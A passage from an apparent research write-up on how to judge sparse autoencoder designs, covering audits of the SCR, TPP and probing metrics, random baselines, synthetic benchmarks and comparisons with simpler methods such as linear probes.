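Chanin's third check was whether scores improve as an SAE trains. He used the same four SAEs on which squared error had been very steady, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. TPP rose slightly when the test zeroed 10 latents or fewer, but fell in all four SAEs when it zeroed 50 or more. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, even at its standard setting. The probing, interpretability and reconstruction scores improved throughout.

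The falling scores probably reflect a flaw in SCR and TPP, because both tests also did badly on synthetic data, where SAE quality is known. The falling scores alone wouldn't show this, since longer training doesn't always make an SAE better. For example, training could gradually increase absorption while improving reconstruction, which would lower the score on a good test of disentanglement. Chanin recommends not using either test.

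Chanin found the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable metric apart from the reconstruction scores. Its scores had little noise, rose during training, and separated different designs well. But the test ignores the decoder, so a good score is no evidence that an SAE will work for steering. A fully random SAE also scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the trained one. Chanin ran only a simpler, similar probing test on synthetic data, not this one.

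### Judging a claimed improvement

These results suggest four checks for claims that a new SAE design is better. Matryoshka is a good design to try them on because it had the strongest case in 2025, and SCR and TPP were two of the five tests it won.

The new design needs random baselines trained on the same data with the same settings. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines and reporting the gap between the design and each baseline separately for each test. Each run took them about 12 hours on one GPU, so training the baselines is practical for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The baseline should randomise the half of the SAE that the test uses: the encoder for probing and interpretability, and at least the decoder for reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues did not include Matryoshka in their experiments on real models, so its margin over a random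 version of itself is unknown.

The gap then has to hold across several training runs, several runs of the test, and a range of L0. Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench held over most of the usual L0 range but often disappeared above an L0 of 200. Its best result is the roughly tenfold reduction in absorption that Bussmann and colleagues measured. Chanin did not audit that test, but noise is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

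Synthetic data can show whether an SAE design recovers features that are known to exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using SynthSAEBench to prototype and diagnose designs, then confirming the promising ones on language models. The benchmark is fast, so it makes sense to run it before checks that need more compute. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with their own training settings, TopK came first, with an average nearest-latent similarity of up to 0.83, and Matryoshka came last, at no more than 0.38. The ranking evidently depends on how the designs are trained, so a synthetic comparison needs as much care over tuning as any other.

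The last check is to compare SAEs with well-tuned simpler methods on a downstream task. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant gain in probing from Matryoshka or the other newer designs. SAEBench can't replace this check, because it mainly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so a design could rank first on every test in the suite and still be a worse choice than a linear probe.
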